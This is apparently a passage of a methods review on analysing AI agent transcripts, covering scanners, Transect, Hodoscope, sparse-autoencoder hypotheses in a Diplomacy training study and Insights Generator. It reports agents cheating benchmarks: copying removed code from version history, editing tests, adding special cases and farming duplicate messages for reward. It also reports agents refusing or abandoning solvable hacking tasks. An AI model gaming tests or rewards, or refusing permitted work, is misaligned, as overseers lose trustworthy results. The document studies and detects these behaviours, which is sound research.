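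The April 2026 guide by Dubois and colleagues illustrates its seven steps with Inspect Scout. The analyst defines the purpose, assembles the transcripts, explores them, narrows the question, develops a scanner, validates it against human labels and uses the results. The analyst explores the transcripts before developing the scanner because someone who has read none of them is likely to choose the wrong categories.

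In their running example, agents scored unexpectedly low on hacking exercises. The researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts and saw agents call certain steps "too dangerous" or stop halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few such cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. The researchers then had a language model sort whole transcripts into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance without an open refusal, and persistent refusal.

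The scanner detected refusals with an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 human-labelled samples. F1 combines the share of reported cases that are real with the share of real cases that are reported, and a perfect score is 1. Refusal is fairly easy to recognise, so a scanner for careless checking would probably do worse. The guide names GPT-5 as the scanner model in one sentence but attributes the score to Claude Sonnet 4 in the next, so it is unclear which model achieved it.

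The researchers reviewed the results and found agents that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable. They widened the definition of avoidance to include these agents and reran the scanner on the same labelled set. This adjustment is reasonable, but the second test probably overstates the scanner's accuracy because it reuses that set. The wider definition also changes what the count measures, since an agent that wrongly believes a task is impossible has not refused it in the ordinary sense.

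If a scanner reports only matches, Dubois and colleagues advise also reading a sample of the other transcripts. Suppose a scanner flags 40 of 1,000 transcripts, and a person reads 100 of the other 960 without finding another case. Up to about 3% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 29, could still contain the behaviour.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare behaviour. The guide suggests first running a broad scanner, such as one that flags all internet use, and then having a person check the results for cheating. This finds more cases for the same amount of reading, but a scanner for internet use misses cheating that does not involve the internet.

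The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has also studied cheating in agent evaluations. According to NIST, CAISI contributed several practices from its own research to the guide. Dubois and colleagues cite CAISI's 2025 report on cheating for the advice to use scanners to find tasks with exploitable loopholes, then change the task or restrict what the agent can do.

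### Too many defensible choices

Even a carefully validated scanner depends on choices that another analyst might have made differently. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) lists several: which judge model to use, how to word the criteria, whether to judge single tool calls, passages of reasoning or chains of actions, and which statistics to apply to the answers. The paper borrows the term "garden of forking paths" for how such choices, each defensible, can together lead to a finding that nobody can reproduce.

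An analyst who can choose among three judge models, three sets of criteria, three units of analysis and two statistical methods has 54 possible analyses. Trying several and keeping the clearest result is in effect running many tests. A researcher who wrote down 60 hypotheses can correct for that number, but this analyst may not remember how many analyses came before the final one. This can happen without any dishonesty. It is reasonable to reword a question when the labels look strange, but they may look strange only because they contradict what the analyst expected.

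Transect, which the UK AI Security Institute published in October 2026, builds on Inspect Scout and is meant to limit this freedom. For each family of evaluations, the analyst writes a reusable file that defines the categories. A judge model divides each run into phases and labels each phase with one of these categories. The report shows the labels on a timeline, next to token use and events such as messages from a human operator, and links each label to the transcript.

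An analyst can still rewrite the definitions after reading the first report, but Transect stores them with the judge settings and results, so another reader can compare versions. Analysts can also rename the categories, keep the definitions the same, and check whether the labels change. If the labels change, the judge is relying on the names as well as the definitions.

Transect can have one model judge the same material repeatedly, or several models judge it separately. Pilditch and colleagues stress that agreement between judgements does not prove they are accurate. If three judges all accept "the output looks right" as verification, they agree but may all be wrong. Only comparing their judgements with a trustworthy label, usually from a human expert, can reveal a shared error.

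Transect was demonstrated on a single run in which Claude Opus 4.7 carried out a machine-learning research project and wrote a paper about it. The main agent started sub-agents 79 times, and they produced 89% of the run's almost 13 million tokens. The labels show mostly operational work and manuscript writing, with little sustained generation of hypotheses. A person would have needed a long time to see this in the raw transcript. But without better and worse runs to compare, nobody can tell whether spending more time on hypotheses would have improved the paper.

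One of Transect's standard scanners classifies sub-agents by their instructions, which may differ from what they did. Like MAST, Transect uses a closed list of categories, which can miss unforeseen behaviour. Dubois and colleagues recommend adding an "other" category with a written explanation, which helps if the judge notices that something doesn't fit the list.

### Finding a difference before naming it

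Docent, Inspect Scout and Transect all need someone to suggest what to look for. *Hodoscope*, by Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), presents a tool to help people work that out. (This is not the Zhong of the D5 papers.) Zhong et al. observe that agents rarely all exploit a benchmark flaw equally. One model may find a loophole that others miss, or a model may behave oddly only on the benchmark with the loophole. Hodoscope therefore highlights actions that are unusually common in one group, and a person then decides whether they are a problem.

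It treats each tool call as a separate action. A language model summarises the action and its result in two short lines, one for what the agent did and the other for the likely reason. For example, printing lines 360 to 380 of a file in Django becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file" and "For inspecting surrounding logic". The prompt forbids names of libraries, files and functions, because otherwise the actions would group by software project. The model infers the agent's reason for each action, and can be wrong.

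An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The t-SNE algorithm then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, keeping similar ones close together where possible. Hodoscope estimates each group's density across the map by putting a small smooth hill on each of the group's points and averaging the hills. Every group's density adds up to 1, so a group does not count for more because it has more actions.

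Hodoscope then subtracts the average density of the other groups:

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{g′≠g} f_{g′}(p)

Here p is a point on the map, f_g is the density of group g, K is the number of groups and the sum runs over all the other groups. If a model has a density of 0.30 at some point and the others average 0.02, Δ is 0.28 and the map is red there. Where the model's density is below the others' average, Δ is negative and the map is blue. The reader clicks on points in the red areas to see the original actions.

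Δ summed over a region of the map is roughly the share of the group's actions in that region minus the average share for the other groups. With two groups, this is the validity score V for the hypothesis "the action falls in this region", except that it counts actions instead of episodes. An agent that repeats a command fifty times in one episode can therefore create a red area by itself. Zhong and colleagues use the map only as a guide for readers, not as a statistical test.

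Hodoscope also ranks the actions for readers who prefer a list, starting with the one that has the largest Δ. It then repeatedly adds the action with the highest product of a weight based on Δ and the distance to the nearest action already on the list. Including distance keeps near-identical commands from filling the list. Summarising and embedding nearly 12,000 actions cost about $35.

### An exploit in Commit0

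Commit0 is a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that its makers have removed from software libraries. The makers had left the version history, which contained the original code, in place. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models and found a red area unique to MiniMax-M2.5, where the agent browsed the history, found the original code and copied it. The researchers told the maintainers, who removed the history and ran the evaluation again.

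| Model | Score before repair | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All these scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a test of 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 solved eight tasks before the repair and three after it, and each of the other models solved two fewer. A drop of two tasks could easily be chance for any one model, and the table includes only models that the researchers considered affected. The evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger because its transcripts show the copying. Its average running time also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds after the repair, as expected if it now had to write the code itself.

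The researchers also used Hodoscope to find two known problems. In one case, the coding model iQuest-Coder-V1 had run on outdated copies of SWE-bench whose version history included future fixes. When the researchers compared it with four other models, Hodoscope showed a distinct group of commands for reading that history, which made up only 2% of iQuest-Coder-V1's actions. A language model given one of these commands in isolation did not flag it as suspicious.

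For the other known problem, the researchers compared GPT-5's behaviour on ordinary SWE-bench tasks and on ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by cheating. The map showed several forms of cheating, including changing tests and adding special cases to the code. This is a weaker test of discovery, since two of the three researchers had helped create ImpossibleBench and knew what GPT-5 might do. Each of the three investigations took less than ten minutes of reading and at most 12 actions.

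### How much reading Hodoscope saves

To measure the saving, Zhong and colleagues wrote strict rules that identify clear cases of the misbehaviour, such as an edit to a test file, and recorded how far down each list the first clear case appeared. The table gives the average position over ten random halves of the data. Each row below the first removes or replaces part of the method.

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest on SWE-bench |
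|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Own group's density only, no comparison | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Distance on the map only | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Older, weaker models for summaries and embeddings | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Standard outlier detection (HDBSCAN) | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Compared with reading in random order, Hodoscope reduced the number of actions to read by a factor of 6 on Commit0, about 10 on iQuest and 23 on ImpossibleBench. The saving on Commit0 was small, from six actions to one, because 17% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions there were clear cases, so reading in random order also worked well. Hodoscope was far more useful on ImpossibleBench, where only 1.1% were clear cases.

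Leaving out the comparison between groups (second row) barely changed the result on two of the three datasets, which is surprising because that comparison is the central idea of the method. The commands for reading version history probably have such similar summaries that they form a dense spot on the map even without it. The comparison still helped a little on Commit0, where the first 20 actions contained 5.6 clear cases with it and 3.7 without it. It made a large difference on ImpossibleBench, but the result without it varied widely (mean 62, standard deviation 72).

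Summaries mattered most for iQuest, where removing them moved the first clear case from position 3 to position 31. Replacing the summarising and embedding models with weaker ones from 2024 did little harm. The summariser therefore only has to describe similar actions in similar words. It doesn't need to recognise an exploit, because the reader can do that.

All these positions come from lists for a group the researchers had already chosen, such as MiniMax-M2.5. Someone who didn't know which of the 15 models on Commit0 was exploiting the benchmark might have to look at 15 maps. The measure also stops at the first clear case on the list, which a reader who doesn't know the exploit may miss. Anyone who already suspected the version history could find the same commands instantly with a text search.

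Describing a known exploit to a model can help it find more cases, but not always. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench to the instructions for four judging models. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC rose from 0.619 to 0.684 and GPT-4.1's from 0.679 to 0.712, while GPT-5.4-nano's hardly changed. GPT-5.4-mini, the best judge without examples, got worse, falling from 0.967 to 0.926. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, the share of cheating it detected fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suspect that the examples tied it to particular forms of cheating and made it less likely to recognize others. The same might happen to a validator if its instructions contain too many examples from the episodes that suggested a hypothesis.

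### From groups of models to successes and failures

Hodoscope's published tests compare models or task conditions, not successful and failed episodes. The formula could also be applied to groups defined by outcome, but differences in task difficulty could then create red areas, just as they can create a false validity score. Long episodes would also have more influence than short ones because they contain more actions. An analyst could reduce both problems by comparing runs of the same task and giving each episode the same total weight.

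A map of single actions would also lose the order of the actions, as the per-episode feature values did in the Diplomacy study. An omission, such as never saving the file, adds no point to the map, although successful episodes would have extra points where saving actions appear.

Hodoscope also leaves the hypotheses to a person, who has to look at a red area and describe what its actions have in common. Two people may describe the same area differently. One might write "the agent reads the version history", which is true of many honest programmers, and another might write "the agent copies the removed code from the version history", which describes the exploit. A validator would give very different counts for the two descriptions. A proposer could write the hypotheses instead, with Hodoscope as a first stage, by reading actions from the red areas rather than whole episodes.

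The tool cannot show an exploit that every group uses equally, because the subtraction removes it. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a behaviour in only one or a few episodes may not form a visible cluster on the map. Many red areas will also be harmless, since models differ in style. For instance, a model could word its commit messages differently from other models without affecting its score.

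### What the repairs leave uncounted

The repairs of InterCode and Commit0 are some of the best evidence that language models can help people find real patterns in transcripts, because a repair based on a made-up pattern would have been unlikely to move the score in the expected direction. But both findings concern the environment, where an auditor can install a package or delete a version history. If the hypothesis is that successful agents check their assumptions, there may be nothing in the environment to repair, and someone has to change the agent to test it.

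A successful repair also gives no information about the faults the audit missed. Docent's users found missing programs in InterCode, then found four more broken tasks by hand. Nobody knows how many faults remained in the tasks GPT-4o solved. People who write up audits tend to describe the searches that found faults, so a list of confirmed findings can look equally impressive whether the tool finds most faults or very few.

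Two separate audits of τ-Bench Airline allow a rough estimate of how many of its tasks are flawed. Amazon's team flagged 24 tasks, including 20 (80%) of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues had found. If Amazon's team caught 80% of all flawed tasks, there were about 24/0.8 = 30. The two lists together contain 29 different tasks, so about one flawed task would be missing from both.

This estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that all flaws were equally easy to find. If both teams noticed the same obvious flaws, there were probably more than 30 in total. The estimate also leaves out flaws that let agents pass without doing the work, which the search by Kirgis and colleagues could not find.

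## Evidence from ratings and prediction tests

Researchers can ask experts whether a hypothesis about an agent's behaviour is useful, or check whether it helps a reader tell which group an unfamiliar piece of transcript came from. Both tests take less effort than changing the agent to test the hypothesis. Yan and colleagues used both in their study of a language model learning to play Diplomacy, and found that the hypotheses experts rated most helpful did worst at prediction.

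### Two training runs

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to play France against six other agents. They did two training runs of 25 batches each. Each batch had eight groups of 16 games, for 3,200 games per run, and all the games in a group started from the same conditions. The model's reward kept rising in one run and levelled off in the other. Most of the analyses use 900 games from the run where reward kept rising, 36 from each batch.

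These games have no success or failure label. The model earned 1 point for each supply centre (a territory that supports an army or fleet) it gained and lost 1 for each it gave up, with a bonus of 0.2 for every centre above its starting number. It also earned 0.02 for each message it sent while players were planning their moves, and lost 0.1 for each malformed tool call. The researchers mainly looked for behaviour that became more or less common between early and late training.

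The hypotheses came from two sources. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed 14 after reading the layered summaries, for example that the agent increasingly attacked Germany and had less trouble submitting its orders. The 50 batch summaries cover 1,800 games, twice the number sampled from the good run, so they probably include the bad run too. If so, half of what Claude read came from a run in which the model had stopped improving. The other hypotheses came from sparse-autoencoder features, which were measured only on the good run.

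### From a feature to a sentence

A sparse autoencoder produces numbers, so a language model has to put its features into words. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) first train an autoencoder on numerical representations of the texts. They then fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the autoencoder's features, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and adjust the penalty until the desired number of features remains. Finally, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and names something found only in the first ten. They repeat this labeling step three times and keep the label that best predicts the feature's activity on a sample of 200 texts.

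Unlike in D5, the counting comes first and covers all the texts, so the language model doesn't have to guess where the groups differ. It can still give a real difference the wrong name. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much a poor label can cost:

S(label) ≥ S(feature) − δ

S is the gap in average outcome between texts with and without the feature, or with and without the property in the label. For agents, it would be a gap in success rate. If an agent looked up the region codes in 80 of 100 successes and 30 of 100 failures, it succeeded in 80 of the 110 episodes where it looked them up (73%) and 20 of the 90 where it did not (22%). S is then about 0.51, close to the validity score V of 0.5 for the same data. The loss δ depends on how well the label matches the feature:

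δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(label absent), P(feature inactive))

Precision is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the label. Suppose episodes that activate a feature succeed 40 percentage points more often than the rest, and the feature and its label each apply to 20% of episodes. If precision and recall are both 0.8, δ is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so episodes that fit the label must succeed at least 15 points more often than those that don't. If both are 0.6, δ is 0.5, which is larger than the 40-point difference, so the formula no longer guarantees that episodes fitting the label succeed more often.

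On news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, 45 of the method's 60 hypotheses still predicted the outcome in texts held back for testing, compared with 24 for the best of three rival methods. GPT-4o-mini both helped choose the labels and judged the held-back texts, so the test might not catch a consistent misreading. One rival predicted restaurant ratings slightly better, but its strongest hypotheses included "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which just restates a low rating. Hypotheses that leak the outcome in this way can do well on a prediction test unless someone screens for them.

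The regression can control for other variables (*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, 2026). If the task were one of them, it would favour features that separate successes from failures within a task.

Training an autoencoder takes thousands of texts, more than most agent studies have. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by feeding each text to a separate "reader" model that already has an autoencoder, then comparing how often each feature appears in two datasets. The features gave narrow descriptions, such as asking clarifying questions. A language model comparing the same texts tended to propose broader ones, such as flawed reasoning, and cost two to eight times as much. All the texts were shorter than 2,048 tokens, which is very short for an agent transcript. *Position*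 (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are best suited to this kind of work, listing concepts that nobody has named in advance, because researchers have plenty of other methods for working with known ones.

Yan and colleagues also used a ready-made autoencoder. They measured each feature's correlation with the training batch in eight ways, and a language model described the high-scoring features and rated how interesting each was from 1 to 5. Single features were often uninformative, so the researchers dropped those rated below 3 and had a model group the rest by theme. One theme combined four features, including references to Napoleon and royal titles, and showed that the agent increasingly played France as an emperor.

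### What the experts preferred

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where each came from. They answered yes or no to two questions: whether the hypothesis was clear enough to apply to new examples, and whether it helped them understand the training and was worth exploring further. The table shows the average ratings next to the share of hypotheses that passed the prediction test.

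| Source of the hypotheses | Helpful | Clear | Passed the prediction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Grouped features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 (45%) |

The difference between 0.90 and 0.85 means little with three raters, because it is about 38 yes votes out of 42 compared with 51 out of 60. It is clearer that the experts rated single features lower. A hypothesis rated worth exploring can still be false.

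The rating guide may also have influenced the result. Its example of a helpful hypothesis, that the agent increasingly uses strategic deception to mislead opponents, was almost identical to one from the summaries. Its example of an unhelpful one, about a token at the end of sentences, resembled a description of a single feature.

### Telling early games from late ones

For the prediction test, the researchers took a 250-token extract from one of the first five batches and another from one of the last five. Three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast) judged which extract came earlier, once without the hypothesis and once with it. McNemar's test compared how many answers changed from wrong to right with how many changed from right to wrong. A hypothesis passed if accuracy rose and the p-value was below 0.05.

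Some grouped features greatly improved the judges' accuracy. Knowing that the agent increasingly said "Wait" and corrected itself raised accuracy by 53 percentage points, and knowing about the imperial role-play raised it by 47. However, the difference between 3 of 14 for the summaries and 9 of 20 for single features could easily be due to chance.

The evidence for those two weaker sources is also hard to check. The paper lists results for three single features and six hypotheses from the summaries, none of which is significant. It does not name the twelve that passed. One listed feature raised accuracy by 35 points with a p-value of 0.071. With the stated 50 pairs of extracts, a rise that large could not have a p-value above about 0.02. Either this result used fewer pairs, or the p-values include an unreported correction.

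A more serious problem is that the researchers took one extract from a passage that showed the behaviour and the other from a random passage. Suppose royal titles appear in 5% of passages both early and late in training, so the hypothesis that they increase is false. The researchers would still pick a late extract that contains a title, while the random early extract would have a 5% chance of containing one. A judge who believes the hypothesis and picks the extract with the title, guessing if both have one, would be right 97.5% of the time. The test therefore shows mainly that a judge can recognise the behaviour. Only the correlation with training batch shows that the behaviour became more common.

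The researchers also tried drawing both extracts at random and report that it made little difference. The average gain from features was 7 points with random extracts and 8 without, while the average gain from the summaries' hypotheses was 8.3 points either way. The feature averages are far below the gains of 34 to 53 points for the listed grouped features, so they may come mostly from single features. The averages also suggest that the summaries' hypotheses helped about as much as the features, which the pass rates do not show.

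The judges agreed with each other far more with the hypothesis (a kappa of 0.61) than without it (0.04), and Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the hypotheses carry real information. But judges would agree equally well about which extract contains a royal title even if royal titles had nothing to do with training.

The short extracts put some hypotheses at a disadvantage. An extract of 250 tokens is about half a percent of a game, which is enough to show a royal title or the word "Wait". It rarely shows that the agent proposed a pact while planning an attack, and it can't show that the agent avoided early elimination.

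The grouped features also had an advantage in their wording. The grouping prompt called for descriptions that quoted specific words and would let a monitor tell early samples from late ones, while the summary prompt called only for a concise description of the behaviour.

### Thirty-two volunteers

The researchers repeated the test with 32 people, who gave 277 answers on 18 hypotheses. Each person judged five pairs of extracts without a hypothesis and the same five with one. Without a hypothesis, they answered correctly about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. The table shows their accuracy with each hypothesis and the difference from that baseline in percentage points.

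| Hypothesis | Source | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims spheres of influence ("my territory") | Features | 100% | +52 |
| Focuses more on attacking Germany | Summaries | 89% | +41 |
| Plays an emperor | Features | 83% | +35 |
| Issues ultimatums | Features | 80% | +32 |
| Builds coalitions against shared enemies | Features | 75% | +27 |
| Analyses other players' incentives | Features | 71% | +23 |
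| Asserts military strength | Features | 62% | +15 |
| Reflects on its own manipulation | Features | 60% | +12 |
| Offers explicit exchanges | Features | 46% | −2 |
| Proposes formal non-aggression pacts | Features | 33% | −15 |
| Takes a more aggressive tone | Summaries | 33% | −15 |
| Produces garbled text | Features | 29% | −19 |
| Makes fewer tool errors | Features | 25% | −23 |
| Deceives more in messages | Summaries | 25% | −23 |
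| Takes more risks | Summaries | 22% | −26 |
| Suffers early elimination less often | Summaries | 20% | −28 |
| Uses foreign languages | Features | 20% | −28 |
| Has less trouble submitting orders | Summaries | 0% | −48 |

Ten of the 18 hypotheses lowered accuracy, including five of the six from the summaries. People were right 57% of the time with grouped features and just under a third of the time with the summaries, averaged over hypotheses. The hypothesis about deception lowered accuracy by 23 points, although it was very similar to the rating guide's example of a helpful hypothesis.

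People given a useless hint should still be right about 50% of the time, so accuracy far below that needs explaining. Chance explains part of it. If people saw a hypothesis for half of their answers, each hypothesis had about eight answers, and someone who guesses will get two or fewer of eight right about one time in seven.

People may also have misread the hypotheses about behaviour that becomes rarer. When asked which extract came later, they may have chosen the one that showed the behaviour, even though the hypothesis implied that the other was later. All three of these hypotheses (about tool errors, trouble submitting orders and early elimination) lowered accuracy.

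The volunteers and the model judges disagreed most about the hypothesis that the agent increasingly used foreign languages. Knowing this hypothesis raised the judges' accuracy by 34 points and lowered the volunteers' by 28. The researchers found that several of the volunteers' pairs contained no foreign-language passages. The paper describes a comparison on matched pairs, but every difference in the table subtracts the same 48%, so a hypothesis looks worse than it was if its five pairs happened to be difficult.

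Yan and colleagues conclude that hypotheses that seem interesting can be worse than useless to readers. The study has only about eight answers per hypothesis, too few to establish this for most of the ten hypotheses, but it gives a good reason not to treat a high rating as evidence that a hypothesis is useful.

### Late training is not the same as success

Even perfect scores on these tests would only show that a hypothesis identifies the stage of training. Reward rose during the good run, so any behaviour that became more common will tend to correlate with higher reward, whether or not it helped. Imperial role-play might help the model win games, or training might have reinforced it by accident, and another run might have produced a different persona. Nine hundred games from one run aren't enough to determine whether the role-play helped, because they all come from the same sequence of updates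 to one model.

The researchers also looked for features that correlate with a game's reward, which is closer to comparing successes with failures. They report that about the same share of these hypotheses passed the prediction test, but they do not list the hypotheses. Their data would allow a stricter comparison between high-scoring and low-scoring games in the same group of 16, which also come from the same stage of training.

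### A warning before the reward changed

The good run and the bad run earned similar rewards until batch 9. But from batch 6, a simple classifier using 20 features could tell which run a game came from with an AUROC of at least 0.8, and after batch 9 it was nearly perfect. Most of the classifier's performance came from one feature, which corresponded to the agent correctly using the tool that ends a phase of the game. This feature changed sharply in the good run from batch 6 but stayed roughly constant in the bad one.

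This is a plausible reason for the bad run's failure, since an agent that does not end its phases properly will struggle to use anything else it learns. The claim that the feature gives an early warning is less convincing. A classifier can separate two runs by any difference in style, and the researchers already knew which run had failed. Among 262,000 features, some would probably have diverged before the reward did, whatever the cause. Someone would have to choose this feature in advance and watch it in new runs to show that it gives a warning. At that point, they could count how often the agent used the tool correctly, without needing the autoencoder.

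### Duplicate messages and diary entries

The features also revealed a flaw in the reward. One tracked duplicate messages, which earned the agent 0.02 points each in the movement phases, so fifty copies were worth about as much as a captured supply centre. While investigating, the researchers noticed that the agent had also begun writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. They checked both behaviours with plain text searches, so the finding does not depend on a language model's judgement.

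Yan and colleagues interpret the diary entries as a rewarded habit spreading to a similar action that brings no reward. Training may instead have made the model more repetitive in general. Garbled text seems to have become more common in the same run, which suggests that the model's writing was deteriorating in other ways. Retraining the model without the message bonus would help decide between these explanations, but the researchers did not do this.

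### Ten behaviours in a prompt

To test whether the hypotheses describe good play, the researchers added ten of them to the instructions of the original, untrained model and had it play France. Its average score was 43.65 (standard deviation 8.06), compared with 38.20 (standard deviation 2.24) with the standard instructions. The paper reports this as a 14.2% improvement.

It describes ten games in each condition and gives a t-statistic of 2.91 and a p-value of 0.006. With n games in each condition, the statistic is

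t = (43.65 − 38.20) / √((8.06² + 2.24²) / n)

With n = 10 games in each condition, the t-statistic is 5.45/2.65 = 2.06, and the p-value is slightly above 0.05. With n = 20, it is 5.45/1.87 = 2.91, the reported value. Either the researchers played 20 games in each condition, or they used the wrong sample size in the calculation. If they played 10, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about zero to 11 points, and the result is borderline.

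Even if the gain is real, it could have come from the example excerpts in the prompt rather than the behaviours. The prompt included three excerpts for each behaviour, and some give exact opening moves that an untrained model could copy. The excerpts also do not always fit their headings. One example of calculated risk-taking is a plan to "secure safe moves, avoid early conflict". A control prompt with randomly chosen excerpts from the trained agent's games would show how much the examples contribute on their own.

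The paper attributes all ten behaviours to grouped features, but two, the focus on Germany and the risk-taking, match hypotheses from the summaries. Three of the ten (risk-taking, formal pacts and explicit exchanges) had lowered the volunteers' accuracy. They may still be good advice, since a useful behaviour can be hard to spot in a short extract. But the researchers acknowledge that they tested all ten together, so readers cannot tell from the score whether those three helped the agent, made no difference or held it back.

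## Evidence from changing the agent

A habit that is more common in successful episodes, such as reading a file back, may not cause success. Comparing existing transcripts cannot show whether it does, but an experimenter can test this by telling the agent to do it in a randomly chosen half of new runs. The two halves then differ only in the instruction and chance, so a clear difference in success must come from the instruction.

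But an intervention tests a change to the agent, and the change can work for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis. Suppose an analysis wrongly blames the sales database agent's failures on misspelt column names. An engineer who opens the code to deal with the spelling notices that the agent never looks up the region codes and fixes that, which raises the success rate. The analysis was useful even though it was false. A true analysis can also fail to help, for instance if the agent's model is too weak for the task.

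### Scouts and investigators

The most extensive experiments of this kind come from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that adapts D5's split between proposer and validator to agent transcripts. A coordinating model sends out Scouts, which typically sample 50 to 200 transcripts each and propose hypotheses with supporting quotations. An Investigator then tests a single hypothesis by having a smaller model extract the relevant feature from the transcripts and comparing how often that feature appears across outcomes. It marks the hypothesis confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. Only confirmed hypotheses go into the final report, each with a frequency, cited transcripts and usually a suggested fix.

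The transcripts stay in a Python environment, and the models mostly receive the results of code they run there, so the collection can be much larger than any prompt. Scouts also look for steps the agent left out, which a text search can't match directly. A Scout searches for what an agent would have written if it had taken the step, then checks which group has less of it.

The validation is less strict than D5's in some respects. An Investigator is designed to test its hypothesis on every transcript, but its instructions also allow "a large representative subset". The same episodes can both suggest a hypothesis and confirm it, because the full collection includes the transcripts the Scouts have already read. Each of the main collections has 236 to 296 transcripts, and a Scout's sample can include up to 200. The published instructions call for p-values but don't mention correcting for the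 number of hypotheses.

### Ninety-four wrong models

The paper's sample finding comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The agent answered 59 of 250 correctly. Of the wrong answers, 112 came from runs that used Python. According to the finding, the code in 94 of these runs (84%) ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model, and none of the 19 runs that cross-checked their result detected the mistake.

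There is no figure for the correct runs that used Python, so the finding has no validity score. The missing figure is probably close to zero, because an agent that calculates with the wrong model will rarely get the right answer. "The code implemented the wrong model" nearly means that the answer was wrong, so the finding is a case of outcome leakage.

The cross-checking result has a similar problem. The wording suggests that all 19 runs ended in a wrong answer. If so, the count probably excludes runs whose cross-check caught the error, because they would have ended in a correct answer. Comparing how often correct and incorrect runs tried their model on a simple case with a known answer would be more informative, because an agent does this before the outcome is settled and a validator can look for it in both groups.

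Manglik and colleagues recomputed the 112 from the recorded outcomes and got the same number. They say they could not check the 94 this way because it depends on a model's judgement of each calculation.

Manglik, Chatrath and Xue (2026) give a better example in *Insights Generator*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. In 17 runs on SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark of tasks in Excel workbooks, the agent tried to repair a problem with the workbook by switching on a setting called fullCalcOnLoad. The setting has no effect in that environment, and all 17 runs failed. Anyone can check this with a text search, and it implies that no successful run used the setting. Even on the benchmark's harder type of task, where about 73% of runs failed in the paper's main collection, 17 runs would all fail by chance only about once in 200 times. But an agent probably uses the setting when something has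 already gone wrong, so forbidding it might not make any of the failed runs succeed.

### Engineers with a report

For their main test, Manglik and colleagues recruited professional software engineers who build agents and gave each a report, a coding assistant and a fixed amount of time to improve an agent's scaffold. Half the engineers received a report from Insights Generator, and the rest received one from CC Subagents, a setup in which Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code sends out subagents. The engineers did not know which system had produced their report. The researchers then ran each modified agent on tasks the engineers had not seen.

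They did this for SpreadsheetBench and for APEX-Agents, a harder benchmark of long tasks in law, banking and consulting.

| | SpreadsheetBench | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers per group | 6 | 8 |
| Time allowed | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Unmodified agent | 27.0% | 19.44% |
| After changes, with a CC Subagents report | 43.2% | 18.40% |
| After changes, with an Insights Generator report | 57.4% | 20.49% |
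| p-value for the difference between reports | 0.016 | 0.053 |

The 14-point difference on SpreadsheetBench is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of engineers, because it stays statistically significant whichever engineer is left out. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, however, from 3.6 to 24.8 points.

It is less clear how much the difference reflects the systems themselves. Everyone in a group read the same report, so the experiment compared only two reports. Either system might have produced a better or worse report on another run, and a test with twelve engineers can't show how much that matters. The experiment also doesn't test whether separating proposing from checking helps, because CC Subagents also used scouts and investigators. CC Subagents lacked the shared Python environment and the tools for extracting features from every transcript.

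The 30.4-point gain over the unmodified agent is even harder to credit to the report, because no group of engineers worked without a report. The paper also lists the model that ran the modified agents as GPT-5.2 in one place and Claude Opus 4.6 in another. If the baseline and the modified agents ran on different models, part of the gain came from the model. This would not affect the comparison between the two groups.

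On APEX-Agents, the difference between the reports is three tasks out of 144. Engineers with an Insights Generator report produced agents that solved 29.5 tasks on average, compared with 28 for a single run of the unmodified agent. But five other runs of the unmodified agent on the same tasks averaged 30.8. Two hours of work by experienced engineers therefore seems to have produced no measurable improvement with either report.

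Twelve experts also rated the 23 findings in a pair of SpreadsheetBench reports, one from each system, on a scale of 1 to 5. The averages were 4.25 for Insights Generator and 4.22 for CC Subagents. Insights Generator scored 0.17 points higher on depth and CC Subagents scored 0.14 points higher on correctness, but neither difference is significant. The raters agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

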